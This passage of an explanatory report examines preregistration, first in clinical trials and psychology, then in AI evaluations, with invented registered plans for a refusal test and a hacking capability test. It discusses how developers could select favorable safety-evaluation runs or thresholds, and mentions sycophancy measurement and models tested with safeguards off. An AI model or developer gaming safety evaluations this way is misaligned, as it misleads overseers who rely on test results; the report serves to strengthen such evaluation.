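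The FDA has become somewhat more active this year. In March it reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty to report results, after finding that 29.6% of eligible trials had none in the registry (Citeline, *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results*, 2026). In October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026).

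About 70% of eligible trials had reported results, despite the low risk of a fine. Some sponsors may comply because the law requires it or because they would otherwise be named on a public list. But the remaining 30% is a serious gap if failed trials are overrepresented in it, and we can't tell that from the overall percentage.

### Flexible analysis and failed replications in psychology

In psychology, concern centered on the choices researchers make during analysis. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with no real effect. The simulated researchers could choose between two outcome measures, add participants if the first result was not significant, adjust for gender, or drop one of three experimental conditions. Each choice alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between 8% and 13%. All four together raised it to 61%.

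They also used such choices in a real experiment to reach an impossible conclusion. When they adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" appeared almost a year and a half younger than students who had heard a different song. The simulation and the experiment show how badly flexible analysis can distort results, but not how often psychologists analyze data this way.

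In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its attempts to repeat 100 studies from leading journals. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), 97% of the original studies had reported a significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did, and the replicated effects were about half as large.

A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding false. If an original study had a p-value of exactly 0.05 and its estimate of the effect was perfectly accurate, a repeat of the same size would reach significance only about half the time. Differences in participants or procedure can also make a replication fail. The halving of the average effect is harder to explain by chance, and it is what selective reporting would produce. But the project didn't test which practices had caused it, or whether registration would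 have prevented it.

### Preregistration and registered reports

Psychologists responded with two reforms. In ordinary preregistration, researchers post a plan in a public registry, run the study and then submit an article to a journal as usual. In a registered report, they submit the plan to the journal. Reviewers assess the question and the methods, and the journal decides whether to accept the article before anyone has collected data. The journal therefore can't reject the article because the result is negative.

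Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 standard articles in psychology. The results supported it in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the registered reports.

A gap of 52 points is too large to be chance, but researchers chose which format to use. They may prefer a registered report when they expect a negative result, since the format guarantees publication. Many of the registered reports were also replications, and researchers sometimes replicate a finding because they doubt it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the format.

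Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones without preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included an advance calculation of the number of participants needed. But they did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. Vaccaro reads the wider literature more favorably, citing studies that found smaller effects and more negative results in preregistered work.

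Both formats require a plan in advance, but registered reports add expert review of the plan and a promise to publish. These additions may explain much of the apparent success of registered reports, although differences in who chooses each format could also contribute.

### Whether registration helps a weak theory

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, object that registration addresses the wrong problem. In their view, a statistical test is informative only if the prediction follows closely from a theory. Suppose a psychologist with a theory that stress "affects" memory registers the prediction that stressed people will recall fewer words, and the experiment confirms it. Recalling more words would have fit the theory equally well, so the psychologist learns almost nothing about the theory, even though the test was honest.

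Supporters sometimes reply that writing a plan makes researchers think harder about their theories. Szollosi and colleagues see little reason to expect that. A researcher with a vague theory can fill in a registration form as easily as one with a precise theory.

Registration can't ensure that a prediction follows from a theory, but this matters less for most clinical trials. A trial that tests whether a drug reduces deaths within a year is useful even if nobody knows how the drug works, and registering the outcome protects the result from selective reporting. The limitation matters more when researchers treat a result as support for a general explanation. Registered reports partly address this, because reviewers assess the plan before the study begins and can reject a prediction that doesn't follow from the theory.

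### Which features mattered

The systems differ in when researchers commit to a plan, who can see it, who compares it with the results, and what happens if the two don't match.

| System | Plan due | Public | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug approval | Before the trial | Only partly, and later | FDA statisticians, using the raw data | The company may not get approval |
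| Journal editors' rule | Before the first participant | Yes | Editors, often poorly | Rejection, seldom applied |
| US law of 2007 | Within 21 days of the first enrollment | Yes | Registry staff and outside groups | Fines, very rarely |
| Ordinary preregistration | Before data collection | Usually | Readers, if anyone | Loss of reputation |
| Registered reports | Before data collection | Varies | Reviewers, before and after the study | The journal may withdraw acceptance |

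A registered plan must first be early and specific, because nobody can check results against one that is late or vague. Public access matters most when the official checker fails or serves a different audience. For years, the FDA could rely on its private records for its own decisions about antidepressants, while doctors were misled by published articles. Public registries let Goldacre and colleagues find switched outcomes that journal editors had missed.

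Checking results against the plan seems to work best before a decision that the researchers care about. FDA staff do this before approving a drug, and reviewers of registered reports do it before the article is published. A correction letter arrives after publication, when the authors and the journal both have reasons to resist it. This comparison is suggestive at best, since the systems cover different kinds of research and no one has randomly assigned studies to them.

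The clearest evidence on sanctions comes from the journal editors' deadline. According to the 2022 antidepressant study, registration rose by 73% within five months in 2005. Such a sudden rise is hard to attribute to a gradual change in research culture. The threat of rejection evidently persuaded many researchers to register, but the 2008 articles show that it did much less to make them register clearly or follow their plans.

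## Experiments on undisclosed choices and preregistration in AI research

Repeating an experiment on a language model costs almost nothing compared with repeating a clinical trial, so AI researchers can easily try many versions and publish only one. Recent experiments show that doing this would often produce the result a researcher wanted. There is less evidence that preregistration prevents this practice, and none of it comes from developers' tests of their own models.

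### One question and 2,430 versions of the experiment

Vaccaro tested how much a researcher's reasonable choices alone could change a finding about AI models, in this case about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, producing 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment.

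Each version received a score that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if the anchor pulls estimates toward itself. People typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. Reporting that three models agreed would have been a weak check on the result, because a researcher could have picked those three from 84 possible sets among the nine models.

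Vaccaro displayed the scores as a specification curve, a method described in *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020). The researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and plots the results from lowest to highest. If the whole curve lies on one side of zero, the direction of the effect doesn't depend on those choices. Vaccaro's curve crossed zero, so readers could have learned little from any single result.

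The range probably overstates the freedom a researcher would have in practice. Each version used one question, whereas a real study would average over several, and some of the spread reflects real differences between models. Vaccaro also didn't vary temperature or seed, so the simulation doesn't show how much those settings alone could change the results.

A much larger experiment concerns research that uses models to label texts, for example by political position. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. For 68.3% of the hypotheses with a real effect, at least one combination reversed its direction.

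The 94.4% measures how often researchers could find a false positive by searching across configurations. It is less surprising than it looks, because 56 independent tests with a 5% error rate each would produce at least one false positive about as often. But researchers who chose a reasonable configuration without searching would still have reached wrong conclusions about 31% of the time with the best models and half the time with the smallest. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the configuration and reporting every combination tried.

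### Why cheap reruns hide selection

Vaccaro attributes the problem to the combination of cheap trials and many open choices. Experiments on people also leave many choices open, but participants are expensive. With 100 people per version, the anchoring search would have needed 243,000 participants. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring rules are fixed. Experiments on AI agents are cheap and leave almost every choice open. By this reasoning, a developer's private agent test offers more room for selection than a refusal test on a public set of prompts.

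Horton and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion in 2023. They saw little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. At that rate, someone could run all 2,430 versions one after another for $2,430 in about 20 hours. Vaccaro replies that cost used to discourage such searches and that registration now has to.

Horton's argument is stronger when outsiders can rerun the experiment as cheaply as the researcher did, since they can try the versions the researcher left out. For safety tests they often can't, because the prompts are secret or the provider has changed the model. Published code is of limited help because it reproduces the version the researcher chose but doesn't reveal the others.

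*Specification Before Generation* (2026), a registered comparison of code written by five models, uses a "one-shot rule" to prevent researchers from publishing the best of several runs. Once generation begins, they may not regenerate any output for any reason. Four dated addenda, all written before generation, record changes to the plan, including an increase in the sample from 40 to 50. Readers still have to trust that nobody made a private run before the registered one.

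### A registered study of 60,112 safety answers

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a large preregistered study, mainly examined whether a model's scores on safety benchmarks change when it runs inside a scaffold, which is software that organizes several calls to the model. It tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them).

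Two scaffolds lowered the overall safety rate by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts for separate calls, lowered it by 7.3 points. Part of that loss seems to be a measurement problem, because most of the separate calls left out the multiple-choice options. In a follow-up with five models, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none for Llama 4.

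Gringras fixed the sampling settings as far as the models allowed, with temperature 0, constant seeds and one answer per condition. GPT-5.2 doesn't accept a temperature, but excluding that model changed the map-reduce effect only from 7.3 to 7.4 points. The study therefore measures the effects of scaffold, format and scoring, but doesn't estimate how much the scores would change with temperature or seed.

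The best-known result comes from a separate experiment, which showed that format changes measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. Five models answered 220 questions in two formats, directly and through a simple scaffold, giving 4,400 answers.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
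| Avoidance of bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI models | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Gringras fixed the design of this experiment before collecting data but did not register it. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so the differences between formats combine the effects of format and grading.

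On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in the multiple-choice format, but Opus 4.6 won by 75.0% to 60.0% in the open-ended format. Whatever caused the reversal, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have truthfully published only the results from the format in which its own model won.

### What the registration revealed

The original plan included a sycophancy test that turned out not to measure a safety property. Its items were factual questions about AI models, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. After using these items in early data collection, Gringras wrote an addendum that added 500 opinion questions in which a user pushes for a particular answer, and the original items became a control.

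The registration and its addendum let readers check whether replacing the original questions affected the conclusion. Without them, readers might have seen only the new questions. The replacement apparently did not affect the map-reduce result, since map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 versions in Gringras's main specification curve, including the six that leave out sycophancy. The registration also lets readers see which predictions failed. The results confirmed one of the four predictions about particular benchmarks.

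The plan specified a language model as the grader for the refusal tests, but an earlier version of the paper used keyword matching instead. The revised version returned to the registered grader and compared the two methods, which agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect). Keyword matching would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, it flagged 39.3% of intermediate calls as leaking information, compared with 4.4% under the registered grader. It also showed a 14.2-point drop for DeepSeek on borderline questions, where the registered grader showed a 3.6-point rise. The fifth finding, that map-reduce reduced excessive refusals, was similar under both methods, at 13.7 points with the registered grader and 15.3 with keyword matching.

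Registration did not prevent the switch to keyword matching or the change in the token limit, but it let readers identify both as departures from the plan. The plan allowed 2,048 tokens for calls within scaffolds, but a configuration error limited every call to 1,024. On the refusal tests, 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's logged answers ended with a call of at least 1,000 tokens, so the limit may have cut many of them short. For GPT-5.2, the figure was 2%.

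A second registration, for a follow-up experiment, had less effect. It called for new questions, but all 600 questions had already appeared in the main study. Gringras did not run the registered statistical tests and presents the follow-up results as descriptive only.

The plan and the specification curve both failed to reveal some errors. In a side test of commercial agent software, the scoring program sometimes read the pronoun "I" as a choice of answer I. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers, and correcting it reduced the gap between two products from 48 points to 15. Gringras also excluded 2,000 answers that were recorded under Gemini 3 Pro but came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

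An automatic check can catch a substituted model during the test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), another registered study, uses a program that compares the model identifier returned after every call with the registered one and stops if they differ. Its registered plan also specifies temperature 0 for Claude Opus 4.7, which doesn't accept that setting, so registering a setting doesn't guarantee that the model used it.

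### Registering an analysis before the model exists

A registry shows when a researcher filed a plan, but not whether they had already tried it. This is a greater problem for AI research than for clinical trials, because researchers can query a released model at any time. *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of academic AI evaluations, says it was registered before the paper was posted, but that alone doesn't establish that the plan came before the results. The audit found that only 18.4% of 4,766 papers gave an explicit evaluation date, so readers of most papers couldn't check whether a plan came before the evaluation, even if one existed.

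In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), of Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon universities, propose a protocol to reduce p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A researcher settles the prompt, sampling settings and analysis on current models, then registers them with a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher then runs the confirmatory test on the first qualifying model released after registration. Nobody outside the model's developer can have tuned the analysis to that model, because it wasn't available when the plan was registered.

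The team tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the team took the true share to be zero. In the other, models judged which of two days had fewer calories in 100 pairs of food diaries, and should have chosen the second day half the time. The team used eleven configurations, varying the prompt, temperature, top-p and number of items per request. They counted a false effect if a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

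Across 20 models from four companies, the next model removed 17 of 23 false effects on the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%). These figures match the published scores, although one of the 20 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gave no usable answers on either task. The same scores allow a comparison with configurations that nobody had selected:

| | Reviews | Diaries |
|---|---|---|
| All usable combinations of model and configuration that showed a false effect | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
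| False effects that persisted on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Models with a false effect under at least one configuration | 12 of 19 (63%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

The first row shows that most configurations produced no false effect. A randomly chosen one would have been "blocked" 88% of the time on the reviews and 76% on the diaries, so blocking rates of about 73% don't show that the next model is especially resistant. On the reviews, a configuration that had produced a false effect once was about twice as likely as average to do so again, which suggests that some of the tuning carried over.

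The third row better shows the protocol's value. A researcher who could search all 11 configurations could have found a false effect on the diaries with 15 of 18 models. Committing to one configuration in advance reduced the chance of finding one to about one in four.

Many of the false effects on the diaries were probably due to chance. If each answer were a coin toss, 31% of configurations would produce the second day at least 53 times out of 100. The plainest prompt crossed the threshold on five models, and a prompt that hinted at the desired answer crossed it on only four.

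Two of the configurations should have been equivalent, because they used the same prompt at temperature 0 and differed only in top-p, which has no effect under greedy decoding. Their diary scores still differed by two points on average, and on four of 18 models only one of the two crossed the threshold. The serving system, ignored settings or the random order in which the models saw the two days could explain this. Whatever the cause, a researcher could have obtained the desired finding on those four models by choosing between the two configurations.

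Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered on March 25, 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Of the seven false effects that had occurred with the previous model, one persisted with Grok 4.20. This result covers only one pair of models, so it adds little to the larger comparison.

The protocol still blocked at least 60% of false effects when the simulated researcher chose the most promising configuration, and at least half when only one company's models qualified, though some of those samples were small. When the team built real effects into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model did. The average wait for a new model was 14.5 days.

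A determined researcher could still try all 11 configurations without disclosing the search, by registering each one separately and revealing only the one that worked. Registries offer some protection, since AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and the Open Science Framework eventually makes plans public.

### When the evaluator gains from the result

Academic researchers usually benefit from finding an effect, while a developer testing its own model often benefits from a high refusal rate or a dangerous-capability score below a threshold. Searching through settings for a favorable result works the same way in both cases. None of these studies examined developers' unpublished runs, so they show that developers could select results, not that any developer has done so.

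The next-model protocol would protect readers less if developers used it themselves, because a developer can test early versions of its next model and chooses the release date. The developer would have to register its plan before it had a version to test. An outside evaluator could more easily register a plan before receiving access, and the date of access would then be evidence that the plan came first.

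The protocol is also less suited to safety reports, because their claims are about one particular model. A newer model can check a conclusion about food diaries, which should hold whichever capable model reads them, but it can't confirm a claim about its predecessor. A developer could still settle the prompts, harness, grader and sampling settings on an older model, register them and then test the new one.

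Reusing settings frozen on an older model would work well for a refusal test, where the aim is often to compare a model with its predecessor under the same conditions. It is riskier for a dangerous-capability test, because a newer model may need a larger token budget to show what it can do. The frozen settings could therefore understate the new model's ability, which is the error that a developer hoping for a low score has the least reason to correct.

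## What a registered protocol for a safety evaluation would contain

Most entries in a clinical-trial registration have a close counterpart in an AI evaluation, and a developer could write out a protocol containing these counterparts in a page or two. The protocol would fix the sampling settings and the main outcome before anyone saw a result. It would not reveal runs the developer made before filing it, and parts of some protocols are too dangerous to publish.

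### Clinical requirements and their counterparts

| In a clinical trial | In an AI evaluation | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Metric, k and counting rule | Share of all answers that comply, with partial help counted as compliance |
| Number of participants | n items and K samples per item | 500 prompts, ten answers each |
| Treatment | Model version, sampling configuration, system prompt and safeguards | Fixed model ID, temperature 1.0, production filters on |
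| Analysis plan | Grader, exclusions, interval and decision threshold | Named grader with its instructions; no exclusions |
| Stopping rule | Permitted reruns and retries | One full run; retries only after a server error |
| Flow of participants | Count of every run and every answer | Two pilot runs, one abandoned run, one final run |
| Amendments | Dated log of changes, with reasons | Token limit raised on March 3, before the final run |

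An outcome is specific enough if it leaves only one number to report. "Refusal rate" is too vague because a tester can count partial help as refusal or as compliance, and can combine ten answers per prompt by averaging, by majority vote, or as an at-least-once rate over 5 or 10 answers. Those choices alone give eight possible rates from the same answers.

The protocol would state both the number of prompts and the number of answers per prompt, because repeated answers to one prompt are like repeated measurements of one patient. In the earlier example, the model complied 60% of the time with one prompt in six and never with the rest. If a test of that model collected 5,000 answers, the standard error of the estimated compliance rate for all prompts of that kind would be 0.4 percentage points with 5,000 prompts and one answer each, 1.0 point with 500 prompts and ten answers each, and 3.2 points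 with 50 prompts and 100 answers each.

Developers have more reason to leave the decision threshold vague than any other entry. INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation, advises testers to establish first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A registered plan would also state the threshold's value and the rule for applying it, since a score can fall below the threshold while the upper end of its uncertainty interval lies above it.

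Rerun rules matter more here than in medicine because a safety evaluation is much easier to repeat than a clinical trial. Suppose a model's true compliance rate is exactly at the threshold, so each run has a 50% chance of passing. A developer who may rerun a failed test up to twice has an 87.5% chance of at least one pass. The plan can still allow reruns after technical faults, provided testers identify the fault without looking at the score.

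The table does not show that most clinical trials compare two groups. An error in measuring blood pressure affects both groups and largely cancels out. A safety test often compares one model's score with a fixed threshold, so a lenient grader directly changes the result. Testers can partly reduce this problem by running the previous model through the same harness and hiding from the grader which model wrote each answer.

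### A refusal test with 500 prompts and ten samples each

The following plan is invented, but it uses only settings that a developer would have to choose anyway.

| Field | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model, as users get it, comply with fewer than 2% of requests of this kind? |
| Model | Fixed model ID, standard system prompt, production filters on |
| Prompts | 500, drawn at random from a private pool of 2,000 |
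| Sampling | Ten separate answers per prompt; default temperature, top-p and effort; 8,000 tokens for thinking and answer together |
| Main outcome | Mean compliance rate over all 5,000 answers; partial help counts as compliance |
| Second outcome | Share of prompts with at least one compliant answer in ten |
| Grader | Named model version, with instructions attached; one label per answer |
| Check on the grader | People read every answer labeled compliant and 1,000 random others, and report the error rates |
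| Exclusions | None; filtered requests count as refusals, with their number given separately; a person labels any answer the grader can't |
| Decision | Pass if the upper end of the 95% interval for similar prompts is below 2% |
| Reruns | One full run; up to two retries after a server error, never after an answer |
| Published afterward | Counts for each prompt, and a list of all runs with their purpose |

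Suppose the developer then reports a compliance rate of 1.5%. The published counts show that 15 prompts got one compliant answer, ten got two, five got eight, and the other 470 got none. That makes 75 compliant answers out of 5,000, which matches the reported rate. The counts also give an at-least-once rate of 6% over ten samples and, by the subset formula, 4.1% over five.

The standard error for similar prompts is about 0.38 percentage points, so an outsider can calculate a 95% interval of roughly 0.75% to 2.25%. The upper end is above 2%, so the model fails under the registered rule. Without that rule, the developer could have compared the observed 1.5% with the 2% threshold and announced a pass, and no reader could have shown that anyone had changed the standard.

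Readers could also see whether answers were missing. If the counts added up to 4,800 answers instead of 5,000, with 72 compliant, the rate would still be 1.5%. But the plan allowed no exclusions, and if all 200 missing answers were compliant, the true rate would be 5.4%.

A second team with access to the prompts could rerun the test. Its result would usually be within about 0.4 points of the first team's, because ten samples per prompt leave little random variation when the prompts are fixed. A gap of one point would suggest that the model, the filters or the grader had changed.

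The check on the grader has to be that large because compliance is rare. If people read only 200 of the answers labeled as refusals and found no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three, which would mean about 73 missed compliant answers, nearly as many as the grader found. If they read 1,000 and found no mistakes, the limit would fall to about 15 missed answers.

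### A dangerous-capability test with 40 hacking tasks

A hacking test needs a different plan, because testers must first learn how to get the best performance from the model.

| Field | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Could a persistent attacker with modest funds use the model to break into systems like these? |
| Model | Fixed model ID, cyber safeguards off |
| Exploratory phase | 20 separate tasks; for five days testers may change prompts, tools and settings freely, but must log every configuration |
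| Freeze | Testers file the chosen configuration before opening the final tasks |
| Final phase | 40 tasks, ten attempts each, 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Main outcome | pass@5, from the subset formula |
| Second outcome | Mean success rate over all 400 attempts |
| Scoring | A program checks for the hidden string; people read every success for cheating |
| Refusals | Count as failures, with their number given separately |
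| Decision | Add safeguards unless the upper end of the 95% interval for pass@5 is below 50% |
| Reruns | Only attempts that a server or harness error ended, identified before scoring |
| Token limit | If more than 5% of attempts reach it, the report must call the result a lower bound |

At the prices AISI reported for its own hacking tests, 400 attempts would cost about $4,000 on average and at most $24,000. That is a small sum for a company releasing a leading model, though not for many academic groups.

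Registering k closes the loophole in the earlier Cooling Tower example, where the choice between the mean rate and an at-least-once rate decided whether the model crossed the threshold.

The decision rule puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer. If pass@5 is close to 0 or 100% on most tasks, the model avoids extra safeguards only if it scores below about 35% on 40 tasks, or below about 42% on 160. A developer who considers the rule too strict can therefore build more tasks, which also makes the test more informative. The opposite rule, adding safeguards only when the lower end of the interval passes 50%, would reward a developer for testing on as few tasks as possible.

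An outsider could use the published log to check that the freeze came before the first final attempt and that every task had ten attempts, and to count the configurations the testers had tried. But someone with expertise in hacking would have to read the configurations to judge whether the testers had tried hard enough.

### What existing guidance covers

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a six-phase procedure for registering an AI evaluation. In the first three phases, testers set the goals, choose the methods and the analysis, and write a project plan. They then file everything in a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately, before collecting data. After data collection and analysis, they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues regard these two filings as the minimum.

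They also want testers to separate the purpose of a test from its technical objective, because many evaluations start with what to measure and never state why. They criticize recent model reports from the largest developers for giving little information about whether the company tested the model on other benchmarks and left them out.

There is no evidence yet that PREP-Eval changes results. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with five completed studies by other researchers and one hypothetical case. They designed it mainly for small and medium-sized teams and doubt that it covers everything a large laboratory must do for a leading model. They also leave open who would run the registry.

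Government guidance covers sampling more fully than advance plans. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, mentions preregistration only in its glossary. The entry describes it as best practice and defines it as approving the experiments, and even drafts of the results report, before work on the model begins. This is an internal review, and the definition doesn't require a time-stamped copy that an outsider could later compare with the results.

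Several of the network's other recommendations would cover most of a registered plan. Besides the sampling settings and aggregation rule, the network recommends that testers record the reasoning effort and the exact version of the evaluation code, and tag each log as a debugging, development or final run. A published list of those tags would resemble the flow diagram that medical journals expect.

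To catch faulty serving, the network advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. Without a plan, this could introduce bias, because testers who look for bugs only when they disagree with the developer will miss the bugs that happen to produce agreement. A plan can prevent this by listing the checks that testers will make regardless of the score.

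NIST released AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests, as an initial draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The draft covers how to define objectives, run the tests, and analyze and report the results. The network's July document still linked to this initial version. In November, NIST also published a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from a system's help. NIST is taking comments on that draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until February 22.

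The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), calls for testers to report the model version, the temperature and the prompts, and to disclose any relationship with the developer. It also calls for almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval that reflects how the score could vary on a different set of similar questions, not just on reruns of the same ones. For a score of 83% on 100 questions, it gives a range of 74% to 89%.

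| Guidance | Plan filed before the test | Sampling settings | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Yes, public or private | A sampling strategy defined in advance | Final report explains departures |
| The international network | In the glossary only | Temperature, top-p, top-k, effort, trials per item, provider | Each change, its reason and its effect |
| ISED | Not mentioned | Model version, temperature, prompts | Not mentioned |
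| Vaccaro | Yes, in a public registry | Exact prompts and generation parameters | Unplanned analyses labeled as exploratory |

Vaccaro's template includes both the filed plan and the sampling settings, but it is for research that uses AI agents as experimental subjects. A version for safety evaluations would need to add a decision threshold and the state of the safeguards.

Experts have not agreed that registration is necessary. In a 2026 Delphi study, which polled experts in repeated rounds, participants reached consensus on 27 of 32 proposed evaluation practices, but not on preregistration. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the network agree on transparent, repeatable methods but have not settled what testers should share. Participants in its discussions also did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be.

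### Legal duties

Among these documents, the European Union's code of practice, which demands reproducible evaluations, comes closest to a binding requirement. Carro and colleagues note that companies that sign it must also carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of systemic risks. Two of those colleagues work at the European Commission's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

A company could hardly show that a test is reproducible without recording its sampling settings. But if it had a duty to make the test reproducible, it might meet that duty by giving the settings only to the regulator, without publishing them. Readers of the public model report would then still not have them.

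In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary, and so is the federal framework for testing advanced models. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized the framework but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration has since declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore can't tell whether the framework requires developers to report a temperature or a number of attempts. Neither federal document determines what state laws require.

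### Elicitation that has to adapt

The most serious practical objection to registration is that dangerous-capability tests would probably understate a model's ability if the plan fixed the prompts and tools in advance. Testers learn how to get the best performance from a model by working with it.

A separate exploratory phase answers much of this objection. Vaccaro encourages pilot testing, provided the plan marks where it ends. The network recommends splitting the items into three non-overlapping sets: two to five items for experimenting by hand, 70% to 80% of the total for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score only. It calls testing and tuning on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

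Those percentages suit large question sets better than expensive agent tasks. They would leave 12 to 18 of the 60 tasks in the invented hacking test for the final phase. With 15 tasks, a score near 50% could have a standard error of 13 points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of each set matters more, so the plan above keeps 40 tasks for the final phase.

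Testers can also register how they will search for a configuration instead of the configuration itself. The hacking plan does this by fixing the number of days and the available tasks, and it could state how testers will choose the final configuration. Readers then know how much effort went into the final score.

If testers find a better method after the freeze, they should use it and report the result as exploratory. Carro and colleagues accept any departure that the testers explain, and they reject the common complaint that registration prevents exploration. For a safety decision, a higher score from the unplanned method should normally count, because a success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure may only show that the testers used the wrong prompt. Registration is therefore most useful for checking claims that a model is safe, and it should never be a reason to ignore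 evidence that the model is dangerous.

### Short release schedules

Outside testers may have less than three weeks with an unreleased model, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Carro and colleagues concede that PREP-Eval is poorly suited to very short timelines. In response to the broader complaint about workload, they say that registration mostly shifts work earlier, since testers must choose an analysis eventually. Planning can also reveal, before an expensive run, that a test has too few items to answer the question.

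The full six-phase procedure may be too slow for a release, but the two plans above are much shorter. Because developers tend to repeat the same refusal test on every model, a developer could file one standing plan and add a dated entry for each new release with the model ID and any changed settings. This would make it harder to drop a test quietly after a bad result, because readers would expect a score for every model.

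Carro and colleagues say AISI uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. This is AISI's own account, not a measured comparison, but it is some evidence that preregistration doesn't always cause delay. AISI runs many similar tests, so it probably benefits more from reusing plans than a team testing one model would.

### Hosted models that change

Testers can order their requests to make it easier to detect whether the provider changed a hosted model during the test. In the refusal test, they could run through all 500 prompts ten times, collecting one answer per prompt on each pass. Comparing the first five passes with the last five would reveal a shift of about half a percentage point or more in the invented example. If they instead collected all ten answers to one prompt before moving to the next, a change halfway through would look like a difference between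 prompts.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. It recommends that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. A registered refusal test could follow this advice by listing the changes that would trigger a new run, such as a new filter or a different default effort level.

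After a provider shuts a model down, nobody can rerun the test, but another team can still regrade the answers if the developer has kept them in full.

### Sealed plans

A developer could publish most fields of the two worked plans and seal only the sensitive attachments, such as the prompts or a method for getting past safeguards.

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, makes this possible. It turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one digit changes the string completely. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second file that matches a given string. The developer publishes the string before the test and keeps the file private. Once the developer releases the file, anyone can hash it and compare the two strings.

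An outsider can't work out the contents of a long, unpredictable file from its hash, but could guess the contents of a short form. If the only unknown entries are four possible temperatures, five values of K and ten thresholds, a laptop could hash all 200 possible plans almost instantly and find the one that matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

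If the developer hashed each prompt separately, with its own random number, an outsider could check a sample of them after the test. The outsider could pick 20 of the 500 prompts at random, ask the developer to reveal only those, and check whether they were real harmful requests and matched the hashes published earlier. If all 20 were sound, the outsider could be 95% confident that at most about 14% of the full set was defective. The other 480 would remain secret and usable in later tests.

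### Deposit with a regulator or an independent panel

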